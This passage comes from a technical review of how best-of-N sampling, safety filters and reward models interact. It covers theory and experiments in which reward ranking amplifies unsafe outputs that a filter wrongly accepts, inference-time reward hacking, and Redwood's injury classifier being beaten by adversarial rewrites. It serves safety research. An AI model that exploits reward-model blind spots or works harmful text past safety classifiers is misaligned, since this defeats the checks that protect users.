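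Here, with the best choices of t and s, the general bounds put the unsafe probability at N = 1,000 between 57% and 76%.

### When ranking doesn't amplify

Changing only the rewards of the unsafe outputs can remove the amplification. In every row below, the rewards of the safe outputs still average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and contamination is still 2.5%.

| Average unsafe reward | Standard deviation | Unsafe rate at N = 8,192 | Basis |
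|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 99.96% | simulation |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 69.7% | simulation |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | about 12% | calculation |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.5% | calculation |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0% | simulation |

If unsafe rewards average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, safe and unsafe outputs have the same reward distribution, so the unsafe rate stays at 2.5% for every N. The Np cap is too loose to be useful here. At N = 8,192 it is close to 100%, because the sampler almost certainly produces some accepted unsafe outputs.

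If unsafe rewards average 0.2 with the same spread as safe ones, choosing the output with the highest reward is safer than choosing at random. In the simulation by Wachi and colleagues, the unsafe rate fell to zero by N = 32. They call this an equal-tail control because the noise is the same in both groups, but safe rewards average three standard deviations higher, so a much larger share of safe outputs than unsafe ones gets a high reward. The upper bound explains the fall because, as N grows, there is a reward level that many safe outputs exceed and almost no unsafe ones do.

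If the unsafe average is 0.9, amplification is slower. The rate would eventually approach 100%, but a lead of half a standard deviation raises it only to about 12% by N = 8,192. A difference in spread has a stronger effect than a difference in averages. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scale beats shift" and proves it for normally distributed errors. The spread affects the log-probability of an extreme score in proportion to the score's square, while the average affects it only in proportion to the score. This is why the unsafe outputs win in the original toy problem despite their lower average.

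### Heavy tails and heavier tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions are light-tailed. A very large sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one extreme value, whereas with light tails both quantities tend to contribute.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a learned reward as true quality plus an error and examines the average quality of outputs whose reward exceeds a very high threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, those outputs are on average no better than unselected ones, because a very high reward then reflects a rare, extreme error. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the threshold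 rises.

For quality with an upper limit, Gui and colleagues distinguish three outcomes as N grows, again assuming that errors are independent of quality. With normally distributed errors, quality approaches its maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off above the average. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

The result from Wachi and colleagues requires only that the unsafe group have a heavier tail than the safe one. Both tails can be light, as in the toy problem, where all the noise is normal. The outcome can also be worse than a return to the average, because the system ends up returning unsafe outputs almost every time. This can happen because the reward model's errors depend on whether the output is safe, which the independence assumption excludes. Gui and colleagues found the same effect for general quality. When they made normally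 distributed errors larger for worse outputs, selection could do worse than choosing at random. One simulated reward model deteriorated in this way at large N despite a rank accuracy of 83%.

Evidence that reward models have light tails is therefore only partly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, and the rewards looked approximately normally distributed. Rewards from a smaller model on random text looked similar. These measurements make a return to the average less likely for those models. But they pool all the outputs, so they can't be used to tell whether rewards for unsafe outputs that the classifier accepts have the heavier tail. Kwa and colleagues also expect real errors to violate independence.

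Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) use "heavy tail" in yet another sense in *Best-of-Tails*. They rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call the tail heavy when many outputs have rewards near the maximum.

### How often the top of the ranking goes wrong

To learn whether the tails differ in the harmful direction, researchers must label the outputs that the reward model ranks highest. Gui and colleagues did this for correctness instead of safety. They used public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering five tasks: mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. Thirteen reward models ranked the answers on each task, giving 65 combinations of model and task.

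In 59 of the 65 cases, the top four answers out of 32 were correct at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions all came from the programming task. On that task, one reward model's accuracy peaked at N = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. Two others were about 17 points less accurate at N = 32 than a random choice.

Serious tail failures are thus possible but uncommon in this sample, at least up to N = 32. The result may not carry over to a safety filter's false acceptances. These are a small group of outputs that one model has already misjudged, and a second model trained on similar data could easily misjudge them too. But a reward model trained partly on harmlessness might score them low, and the theorems don't imply either outcome.

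Average accuracy can be a poor guide in theory, but in the same study it predicted almost as well as labels for the top answers. Gui and colleagues tested which measurements predicted where a limit on N would improve results on held-out data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, labels for the top answers scored 0.983 and ordinary rank accuracy scored 0.972. The spread of the reward scores, measured without labels, scored 0.355, which is below chance.

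### What the limit result assumes

The theory assumes independent samples, so it doesn't cover systems that show the model its earlier attempts or steer it towards high scores. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such systems could amplify errors more strongly, but they don't prove this.

The argument assumes a fixed prompt, but it also gives a lower bound on the average unsafe rate across prompts. If the unsafe tail is heavier on at least 5% of prompts, that average eventually reaches at least 5% as N increases. The average can still hide the effect of ranking. Suppose contamination is 5% on every prompt, and increasing N pushes the unsafe rate to 100% on 5% of prompts and to zero on the rest. The average would be 5% both at N = 1 and at large N, and a researcher who plotted only the average could conclude that ranking had no effect.

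Unbounded N is the least realistic assumption. A model with a maximum output length has only finitely many possible outputs, so if no two rewards tie, selection converges on the single accepted output with the highest reward as N grows. For any one prompt, the unsafe rate therefore approaches either 0 or 100%, depending on whether that output is unsafe, even though the sampler may almost never write it.

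If unsafe rewards in the toy problem had a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, their tail would be heavier than that of the safe rewards, whose standard deviation is 0.2. By the theorem, the unsafe rate would then approach 100% as N grows. Yet at N = 8,192 it would be under 0.2%, far below the contamination of 2.5%, and an unsafe output would not become as likely as a safe one until N reached tens of trillions. Ranking would therefore make this system safer at any practical N.

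Tests at small N can also mislead in the opposite direction, by missing harm that appears at larger N. Gui and colleagues prove that if quality, measured from 0 to 1, changes only in the top fraction δ of outputs ranked by reward, the average quality under best-of-N changes by at most Nδ. Unsafe outputs that dominate only the top 1 in 10,000 can therefore change the unsafe rate at N = 256 by at most about 2.5 percentage points. In one set of simulations, a heavy-tailed error that must eventually lower quality, according to theory, had caused no decline by N = 512. The researchers therefore advise against extrapolating a favourable curve beyond the largest N tested.

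### Resampling until something passes

Unsafe outputs can also become common without a reward model. If a system keeps sampling until the filter accepts something, the result depends heavily on what the sampler usually writes. Let u be the unsafe share of candidates, f the share of unsafe candidates that the filter accepts, and g the share of safe candidates that it accepts. Then:

contamination = uf / (uf + (1 − u)g)

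Suppose a filter accepts 1% of unsafe candidates and 75% of safe ones, and 99% of the candidates for one prompt are unsafe. Of 10,000 candidates, the filter accepts 99 of the 9,900 unsafe ones and 75 of the 100 safe ones. About 57% of the accepted outputs are therefore unsafe, even though the filter blocked 99% of the unsafe candidates. If only 2.5% of the candidates were unsafe, the same filter would accept on average 2.5 unsafe outputs and about 7,313 safe ones, so about 0.03% of the accepted outputs would be unsafe.

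For the first prompt, contamination is 57% at any N. A larger N only makes the system less likely to abstain. Going from one draw to 100 raises the chance that it returns something from 1.7% to 83%, and the chance that it returns something unsafe from 1% to 47%. A researcher who counted abstentions as safe would therefore report a steep rise in the unsafe rate as N grows, while one who counted only returned outputs would report no change.

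Across a mixture of prompts, drawing more candidates raises the unsafe share of returned outputs, even with the same filter and no ranking by a reward model. Suppose that 99% of candidates are unsafe for one prompt in ten (the difficult prompts), and 2.5% are unsafe for the rest. With a single draw, the filter blocks nearly every candidate for the difficult prompts, and 0.18% of returned outputs are unsafe. With 100 draws, the system answers most of the difficult prompts too, and the unsafe share rises to 4.8%.

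The rise caused by extra answers to difficult prompts is separate from amplification, though both increase with N. Researchers can tell them apart by comparing filter-then-rank, which picks the accepted output with the highest reward, with a random choice among the accepted outputs from the same draws. The extra answers affect both methods equally, so any difference between the methods comes from ranking.

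In this example, the average number of draws before an acceptance is 57 for the difficult prompts and 1.4 for the others. An output that passes after many rejections deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first draw, even if the classifier gives both the same score.

### An analogy from mathematics and programming

Researchers have studied the same calculation for automatic verifiers that accept or reject answers to math and programming problems. Their results support the argument about safety filters only by analogy, because the verifiers check correctness rather than safety.

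In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) filtered solutions using the basic tests of two programming benchmarks, then checked them against much more extensive hidden tests. Solutions that passed the basic tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For some weak models, even an unlimited number of attempts could not match the accuracy of one attempt by GPT-4o. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports the same relationship on both benchmarks and on a third, CodeContests.

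If wrong answers carry a penalty, there is also an optimal number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found that this number was often below 10, and that it was zero for some weak models. Similarly, in the 57% example, returning an accepted output is worse than abstaining whenever the harm of an unsafe output exceeds about three quarters of the benefit of a safe one.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, derive the upper limit that false acceptances place on accuracy as N grows. It is the contamination formula with g set to 1, expressed as the share of correct answers. They add that false rejections only slow the search, which is true if the filter never accepts a wrong answer. Otherwise, false rejections also increase contamination. In the example above, accepting all the safe candidates instead of 75% would reduce contamination from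 57% to 50%.

In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues grouped mathematical problems by how many attempts a model needed before an answer passed an automatic verifier. Human experts and two language models then examined samples of the passing answers to check for verifier errors.

| Attempts needed | Wrong according to human experts | Wrong according to DS-R1-Qwen-32B | Wrong according to Qwen2.5-72B-IT |
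|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 11.8% | 6.7% |
| 3–4 | 35% | 18.4% | 9.5% |
| 5–8 | 49% | 24.4% | 12.6% |

The share of passing answers that are wrong rises because problems that need more attempts tend to be harder, with a larger share of wrong candidates. Making more attempts at any one problem would not change that share. The language models found the same trend as the experts but missed at least half of the errors in most groups, so relying on them would have made the verifier look much better than it was.

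The analogy's weakest assumption is that the filter accepts the same share of bad candidates on every prompt. Stroebl and colleagues traced much of their effect to problems whose tests were poor, so a verifier's error rate can vary widely between problems. A safety filter may do better on the most dangerous prompts, where harmful answers can be blatant. If it accepted 0.1% of the unsafe candidates for the difficult prompt instead of 1%, contamination would fall from 57% to 12%. If the harmful answers to such prompts were subtle, the filter could accept more than 1% of them, and contamination would rise above 57%.

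## What experiments find when a filter is combined with reward ranking

In theory, ranking by reward can raise the unsafe rate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the reward model scores the filter's false acceptances. Wachi and colleagues tested this with a real language model, safety filter and reward model, and the unsafe rate rose with N. When they replaced only the reward model, the rate fell.

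### The main experiment

The prompts were harmful requests from the benchmarks JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 714 prompts for testing and 179 for calibration. They sampled 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with at most 512 tokens per response, for a total of 228,608 responses. Every selection method chose from this same pool, so no method could do better because it was given better responses to choose from.

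Llama Guard 3 estimates the probability that a response is unsafe, and the system accepted a response if that estimate was 5% or less. It accepted 83% of responses to the calibration prompts. This is a high share for harmful requests, probably because Qwen refuses many of them and Llama Guard accepts the refusals. Beaver then ranked the accepted responses, and the HarmBench classifier classified the selected one as safe or unsafe. For N below 256, the researchers shuffled each prompt's responses 100 times and averaged the results.

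With Beaver, the share of returned outputs that the HarmBench classifier labelled unsafe rose from 9.1% at N = 1 to 13.4% at N = 256.

To separate the effect of ranking from that of answering more of the difficult prompts, the researchers ran a control that picked one of the filter's accepted responses at random from the same N. Filter-then-rank had a higher unsafe rate than the control, and the gap grew as N increased.

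Beaver's scores for the selected responses also rose well above the control's, but a separate measure of quality, which Wachi and colleagues call "safety-aware reward", fell as N grew. For this measure, gpt-5-mini, an OpenAI language model, graded responses from 0 to 1. A safe response that fully met a legitimate request earned 1, an unsafe or useless one earned 0, and a vague or incomplete one fell in between. The decline is harder to interpret than the rise in unsafe outputs, because a dangerous answer and an empty one both earn 0. A plain refusal of a harmful request also doesn't fit either end of the scale well.

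### Two ways to return an unsafe output

Filter-then-rank returns an unsafe output when the filter accepts only unsafe outputs, or when it accepts both safe and unsafe outputs and the reward model scores an unsafe one highest. Wachi and colleagues measured how often each happened.

At N = 1, there is only one candidate, so the entire 9.1% belongs to the "only unsafe outputs were accepted" category. By N = 256, this category had shrunk to 1.6%, while cases in which an unsafe output outscored a safe one had grown from zero to 11.7%. (The two figures add up to 13.3% rather than 13.4% because of rounding.)

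Most of this shift, which Wachi and colleagues take as evidence that competition on reward drove the increase, would occur without any amplification. Suppose one accepted output in ten is unsafe for some prompt. If only one output is accepted, a random choice returns an unsafe one 10% of the time, always because no safe one is available. If 20 are accepted, a random choice still returns an unsafe one 10% of the time, but a safe alternative is almost always available, so nearly all the unsafe cases move from one category to the other.

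The split shows that a lack of safe candidates can't explain the unsafe rate at N = 256, because in most failures the filter had accepted a safe output that the reward model ranked below an unsafe one. Showing that the ranking increased the unsafe rate requires a comparison with the random control or another reward model.

### Replacing the reward model

Wachi and colleagues repeated the test with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in place of Beaver, keeping the responses, the filter's decisions and the HarmBench labels the same. This time the unsafe rate fell to 6.8% at N = 256. The table also includes a later test with a different filter, ShieldGemma.

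| Filter and reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | Only unsafe outputs accepted (N = 256) | Unsafe output outscored a safe one (N = 256) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The 1.6% is the same for both reward models because it depends only on the responses, the filter and the labels. The difference between 13.4% and 6.8% therefore comes entirely from prompts for which the filter accepted both safe and unsafe outputs. On those prompts, Beaver ranked an unsafe output first about 2.2 times as often as Skywork did. Because only the ranking differed between the two runs, this is much stronger evidence that the ranking caused the difference than the shift between categories is.

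The difference between the reward models is also the statistically strongest result in the experiment. At N = 256, every shuffle contains the same 256 responses, so each prompt contributes one outcome. The two rates correspond to about 95 and 48 unsafe selections among the 714 prompts. A simple binomial calculation gives standard errors of about 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points, so the gap is about four times its standard error.

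The changes from N = 1 are less certain. If the rate at N = 1 has a standard error of about 1 point, close to what Wachi and colleagues report for their ShieldGemma test, then the rise with Beaver is about 2.6 standard errors and the fall with Skywork about 1.7. These calculations treat the rates as independent, but the rates come from the same prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller. Even so, the evidence that Skywork is safer than Beaver at N = 256 is stronger than the evidence that it is safer than a single draw.

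### A second safety filter

An appendix describes the same test with ShieldGemma-2B, a safety classifier from Google, in place of Llama Guard. A stricter or looser filter would have changed the results on its own, so the researchers used the calibration prompts to find a threshold at which ShieldGemma's acceptance rate was similar to Llama Guard's. At a threshold of 0.8176, ShieldGemma accepted 82.4% of responses, compared with 83.0% for Llama Guard. Beaver again ranked the accepted responses.

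The unsafe rate rose from 12.1% with a single draw to 14.8% at N = 256. The standard errors were 0.98 and 1.34 points, so the 2.65-point increase could be partly or wholly due to chance. Wachi and colleagues describe the result as qualitatively consistent with the main experiment and don't treat it as a replacement. Abstentions fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, so the N = 256 figure also includes many cases in which a single draw would have returned nothing.

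The appendix also reports that when ShieldGemma accepted both safe and unsafe outputs, the reward model ranked an unsafe one highest 35% of the time. Unsafe outputs chosen this way made up 13.8% of all returned outputs, so the filter must have accepted both kinds in about 39% of cases. It accepted only unsafe outputs in 1% of cases and only safe ones in the remaining 60%.

With the same accepted outputs, a reward model that always ranked safe outputs first would have returned an unsafe one 1% of the time, and one that always ranked unsafe outputs first would have done so about 40% of the time. Beaver returned an unsafe output 14.8% of the time, so a better ranker could have avoided nearly all of its unsafe selections without any change to the filter.

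### What the reward models were trained to prefer

Beaver's developers deliberately left safety out of the reward model. *Safe RLHF* (2023), the paper behind the Beaver models, uses a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness, and evaluators give separate preferences for the two qualities. *Negating Negatives* (2024) describes the version of the Beaver reward model that Wachi and colleagues used. It learned from annotations of which answer was "better" and matched 74% of the annotators' choices in a test set. A companion cost model learned from the annotations about safety.

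The reward model was meant to be used with the cost model. *Safe RLHF* used both to train a language model over three rounds, and the share of harmful responses on its evaluation set fell from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45%. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) also uses two independent models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Wachi and colleagues used only the helpfulness model and relied on Llama Guard for safety, so any unsafe response that Llama Guard accepted was ranked on helpfulness alone.

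If the reward model's scores were unrelated to safety, selecting by reward would give the same unsafe rate as the random control. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier dataset from the same project, reports that its helpfulness reward was "not significantly correlated" with whether an answer was safe. That result covers a whole dataset and possibly a different version of the reward model, so the highest-reward answers to a particular set of prompts could still be more or less safe than average.

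The prompts in this experiment could create such a difference. When a user asks for something harmful, the safe responses are probably mostly refusals, and the unsafe ones give at least part of what the user wanted. Someone judging helpfulness separately from harm would often prefer the unsafe response to the refusal. A reward model trained on those choices could then score the unsafe responses that Llama Guard wrongly accepts higher than the refusals.

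The reward distributions fit this explanation. Unsafe accepted outputs were more likely than safe ones to get Beaver's highest scores, while Skywork showed the opposite pattern. Wachi and colleagues treat these distributions as diagnostic evidence because they come from a limited pool of responses and can't establish what happens as N grows without limit. The distributions also don't show why the rewards differ. To find out, researchers would have to read the selected responses and count the refusals.

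Skywork's better performance is harder to explain. The people or models that supplied its training preferences may have favoured refusals of harmful requests, but Wachi and colleagues don't test this. Skywork and Beaver also have different base models and come from different years, so replacing one with the other changes several things at once. A cleaner experiment would train two reward models from the same base on the same answers, one with comparisons of helpfulness alone and the other with comparisons that also count harm.

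### One sampler and only harmful prompts

All these results come from one sampler, a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2024. A model that refuses more consistently would give the reward model fewer unsafe outputs to choose from. A model whose harmful answers are subtler could get more of them past the filter. The experiment can't show how much either difference would change the unsafe rate.

The unsafe rates are also high because every test prompt asked for something harmful, so 13.4% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would receive unsafe outputs. On ordinary prompts, a helpful answer is usually a safe one, so helpfulness and safety may not conflict. Ranking by Beaver could then leave the unsafe rate unchanged or reduce it, but the experiment didn't include ordinary prompts.

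No human labelled the responses, so Llama Guard's mistakes can't be separated from the HarmBench classifier's. At N = 1, before any search, the HarmBench classifier already classified as unsafe 9.1% of the outputs that Llama Guard accepted. Some of these are false acceptances by Llama Guard, and some are presumably errors by the HarmBench classifier. The comparison between reward models is fair in one respect, because the same classifier labelled the responses for both. But if Beaver happened to favour safe responses that the HarmBench classifier mislabels, part of the gap between Beaver and Skywork would come from the classifier's errors.

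### Adding harmfulness to the ranking score

If Beaver's rankings are risky because they ignore harm, subtracting a penalty for harm should help. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, tested a score of this kind:

score = r − λc

Here r is the reward for helpfulness, c is the estimated harmfulness, and λ is the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0, the system ranks by helpfulness alone. The system has no pass/fail filter, so a very helpful response can still rank first despite high estimated harmfulness.

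The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, and trained the reward and cost models on BeaverTails preferences. For each prompt, they drew 20 responses and returned the one with the highest score. They chose λ on 2,000 calibration prompts to keep the average cost within a set budget. For the Llama model, this gave λ = 0.6, which they compared with λ = 0 and λ = 2.

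They scored the results on 1,024 test prompts in two ways. On the scores from the *Safe RLHF* project's unified reward and cost models, ranking without a penalty produced highly harmful responses. A penalty of 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that didn't retrain the language model, and raising it to 2 reduced helpfulness with little further gain in safety. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same qualities, on a scale from 1 to 10, showed almost no change across the three settings.

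Chittepu and colleagues attribute this near-null result to the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver judges. The researchers argue that GPT-4o-mini was rating overall quality twice and so couldn't detect a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. They recommend using the Beaver judges to measure that trade-off.

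This is plausible, but the Beaver judges may share some mistakes with the models that selected the responses, because those models learned from BeaverTails, which comes from the same research group as the judges. A heavy penalty also makes selection depend more on the cost model, and a related judge would probably agree with that model's choices. The results could reflect either a large improvement in safety that GPT-4o-mini missed or a small one that the Beaver judges overstated. Human ratings of the same responses would help decide which.

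The penalty's effect on estimated cost also levelled off. The figures below are for the Llama model with N = 20, and lower costs mean less estimated harm.

| Cost budget | Penalty weight λ | Average cost of returned responses |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | none |

Raising the penalty weight from 0 to 0.61 lowers the average cost by 0.63, while raising it from 1.66 to 17.37 lowers the average by only 0.14. At that point, the system is choosing responses almost entirely by cost, and the language model rarely generates one that scores better. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that an average can also hide rare, severe failures.

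This experiment supports the idea that the content of the ranking score matters, at least as measured by the Beaver judges. It doesn't measure amplification, because N stayed at 20 throughout. The researchers warn that λ depends on N. A penalty calibrated with 20 responses per prompt would be too strong for a search over fewer, since a smaller search departs less from the sampler's usual outputs.

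*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) added a safety penalty to best-of-N as a baseline for its own method, InferenceGuard. It measured reward and the percentage of responses that stayed within a safety budget on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. Best-of-N and beam search with the penalty came closest to InferenceGuard in the trade-off between reward and safety. The experiment compares search methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of drawing more outputs.

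### Varying N without measuring safety

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, did vary N, with far larger pools of responses. They measured general quality with a gold reward model, and their results show how much the effect of a larger N can differ between reward models trained in nearly the same way. Because they used no safety filter, the results can't show how often a classifier's false acceptances get selected.

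The gold model was AlpacaRM, which was trained on human preferences. The researchers used its scores to label pairs of responses, then trained small proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 of these pairs. In half of the training sets, they made 25% of the labels noisy to imitate disagreement between annotators. They repeated each training run with four random seeds. A 1.4-billion-parameter language model then wrote 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, and the proxies ranked them.

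Three patterns appeared as N increased:

- In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell, as in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues.
- In others, it fell from the start, so a random choice would have been better than any ranking.
- In a few runs with noisy labels, it stayed flat or fell at small and medium N and then rose at large N.

The rise and fall was more pronounced with noisy labels and less training data, though it also occurred without added noise. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that proxies trained on less data make more erratic errors, which can produce a misleading gain at small N. They leave the late recovery, which they call "reward grokking", for future work.

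They also ran a controlled test in which they chose where the proxy would be wrong. They generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and used a reward model's scores as the true quality. The proxy agreed with these scores except at the top, where it gave better summaries lower scores. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, selecting less aggressively did about 10% better than best-of-N from around N = 50. At N = 50, best-of-N picks from the top 5% of the ranking 92% of the time, so errors there affect most of its choices.

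The true quality of best-of-N outputs can change direction more than once as N grows, so a developer who has seen one turning point cannot safely extrapolate from it. Khalaf and colleagues claim to prove that it changes direction at most once. But their theorem places almost no restriction on how true quality varies with the proxy's ranking, and a simple example contradicts it. Suppose that responses are safe in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking, unsafe from there up to the top 1%, safe from there up to the top 0.01%, and unsafe above that. Best-of-N then returns a safe response 51% of the time at N = 1, 7% at N = 6, 94% at N = 500 and 5% at N = 30,000.

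Real reward models may be better behaved than this example, and in the runs that Khalaf and colleagues describe, the gold score changed direction at most once. Still, the fall in unsafe selections with Skywork was measured only up to N = 256, and the unsafe rate could rise at larger N.

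## Whether human raters still accept the selected outputs

Wachi and colleagues used a classifier as the judge, and Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model as a stand-in for human annotators. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also describes this kind of stand-in. People might judge the selected outputs differently, and their answers would depend on what researchers asked them.

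### Three meanings of "acceptable"

"Acceptable" can mean that an output is safe under a written policy, that people prefer it to an ordinary output from the same sampler, or that it isn't degenerate (evasive, padded or a needless refusal).

Suppose a user with a bad headache asks how many tablets of a common painkiller they can take in a day. The answers and verdicts below are invented.

| Answer | Safe under the policy | Preferred to an ordinary answer | Not degenerate |
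|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct limit and says when to see a doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| Declines to discuss medicines | yes | no | no |
| Gives the correct limit after six paragraphs about headaches | yes | perhaps | no |
| Gives a limit that is too high, warmly and confidently | no | yes, if raters don't check the number | yes |

A study that measured only which answer people preferred could miss the danger in the last answer, and one that measured only safety would find nothing wrong with the refusal. In filter-then-rank, the classifier checks safety and the reward model roughly measures preference. Degenerate answers get through if the classifier accepts them and the reward model scores them highly.

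*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates two policies used at OpenAI. The content policy defines which requests are unsafe. The behaviour policy defines the right kind of response, which may be a short refusal, a gentler refusal for someone in distress, or full compliance. If a user asks the model to classify a hateful passage, the model should comply, so a refusal breaks the behaviour policy even though it contains nothing harmful.

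Human raters can also prefer answers that don't serve a policy's purpose. In one experiment, some annotators ranking answers about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions.

### Redwood Research's injury filter

Ziegler and colleagues ran one of the most thorough human evaluations of a filtered language model. They hoped their story-writing system would never, as far as they could tell, write about a character being injured. They chose injuries because ordinary people can recognise them and small models handle the task reasonably well.

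The system took three sentences from a piece of fan fiction and added a fourth. The sampler was GPT-Neo-2.7B, a language model fine-tuned on fan fiction, and the classifier was a fine-tuned DeBERTa V3 with 304 million parameters. A continuation counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal that was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or if it revealed that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would have expected. Illness and death counted as injuries.

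The researchers used human comparisons to find the strictest threshold that barely affected quality. For each prompt, they drew between 4 and 100 pairs of continuations from the unfiltered sampler. Contractors chose the better continuation in each pair or declared a tie, which counted as half a win for each. The researchers could then simulate any threshold without collecting new ratings, by counting how often the continuations it would have let through had won.

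Each classifier's threshold was the lowest injury score at which the 95% confidence interval for the win rate stayed above 48%. The thresholds for the four classifiers in the study were between 0.0017 and 0.0021. An appendix describes the same thresholds as limiting the KL divergence from the unfiltered sampler to 0.5 nats, which is a mild change by that measure and less than the 0.64 nats of best-of-4.

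At these thresholds, the classifiers rejected about 25% of random continuations but 50–60% of those proposed while the system was running. The second figure is higher because the system keeps drawing continuations when a violent scene produces repeated rejections, so such scenes supply a large share of the proposals.

### The quality check

Simulated win rates could be wrong, so Ziegler and colleagues also tested the running system on 5,000 prompts. Raters compared one filtered and one unfiltered continuation of each prompt. With the final classifier, they preferred the filtered one 49.4% of the time (±0.67 percentage points), where 50% would mean no loss. With the other three classifiers, the rate was between 49.2% and 49.6%.

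The loss was slightly larger than the average suggests in comparisons where the filter mattered. About three quarters of unfiltered continuations would have passed the filter anyway, and in those comparisons each side should win half the time. An overall rate of 49.4% therefore implies that filtered continuations won about 47.6% of comparisons against continuations that the filter would have blocked. That loss is still small, but it could be much larger for particular prompts, such as a battle scene in which someone gets hurt in nearly every natural continuation.

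To estimate how often the system would return injurious text, contractors labelled 100,033 new continuations. They marked 2,447 as injurious, and the final classifier accepted two of those. The researchers then gave more weight to prompts on which the system would have had to draw many continuations, since a false acceptance there is more likely to reach the reader. With this weighting, they estimated that about 2 in 100,000 returned continuations would be injurious, compared with about 3 in 100,000 for the baseline classifier. The data could not show whether the two rates differed, and the researchers warned that a few missed errors on heavily weighted prompts could make the true rates substantially higher.

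Both of the final classifier's false acceptances were borderline. In one, a character tells another that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met, which could mean that he was injured, ill or drunk.

These results measure the drawbacks of filtering and how often injurious outputs still get through. They don't measure robustness to a search for high reward, because the system had no reward model and returned the first continuation that the classifier accepted. If 2 in 100,000 of the sampler's outputs are both injurious and accepted, best-of-256 could return such an output on at most about 0.5% of prompts like these, even if a reward model always ranked it first. This limit is imprecise because it rests on only two observed errors.

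### Adversarial training and the later reassessment

The researchers also tried to improve the classifier by training it on its own failures. Contractors first wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, paraphrased these passages to produce more. In a final round, contractors rewrote passages with a tool that showed which words most affected the score and suggested alternatives.

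After all three rounds, contractors using the tool took an average of 26 minutes to find a new failure, up from 13. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The extra training made no measurable difference on ordinary continuations.

Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later called the tone of the team's original announcement "too positive" and said the project had fallen well short of its target. After the paper came out, one of the researchers spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a continuation in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it an injury score of 0.10%, below even the strict threshold.

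A further check showed that the classifier had hardly learned from the most sophisticated examples, which were written with tool assistance. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it scored more than 99% of the tool-assisted passages in the validation set as safe, though contractors had labelled most such passages injurious. Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs that a passage was made with Redwood's tools. If so, the doubled attack time is weak evidence of robustness to other kinds of attack.

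The quality check still holds after the reassessment. Raters found the filtered stories nearly as good as unfiltered ones, and the filter blocked almost every injury on ordinary prompts. But both findings depend on the task. A story can continue in many ways without anyone getting hurt, so the system can easily replace a blocked sentence. A blocked answer to a medical or legal question may be harder to replace, because few other answers would be correct. Ziegler and colleagues say that other kinds of text need testing.

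### Human preference for reward-optimised text

People often like outputs that were guided by a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model on them. They then used reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty, to train a language model to write summaries that earned high rewards.

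In 61% of comparisons, raters preferred summaries from a reward-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those by the people who wrote the posts. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries. On a seven-point scale, raters gave the top mark to 45% of the summaries from a reward-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters and to 23% of the human summaries.

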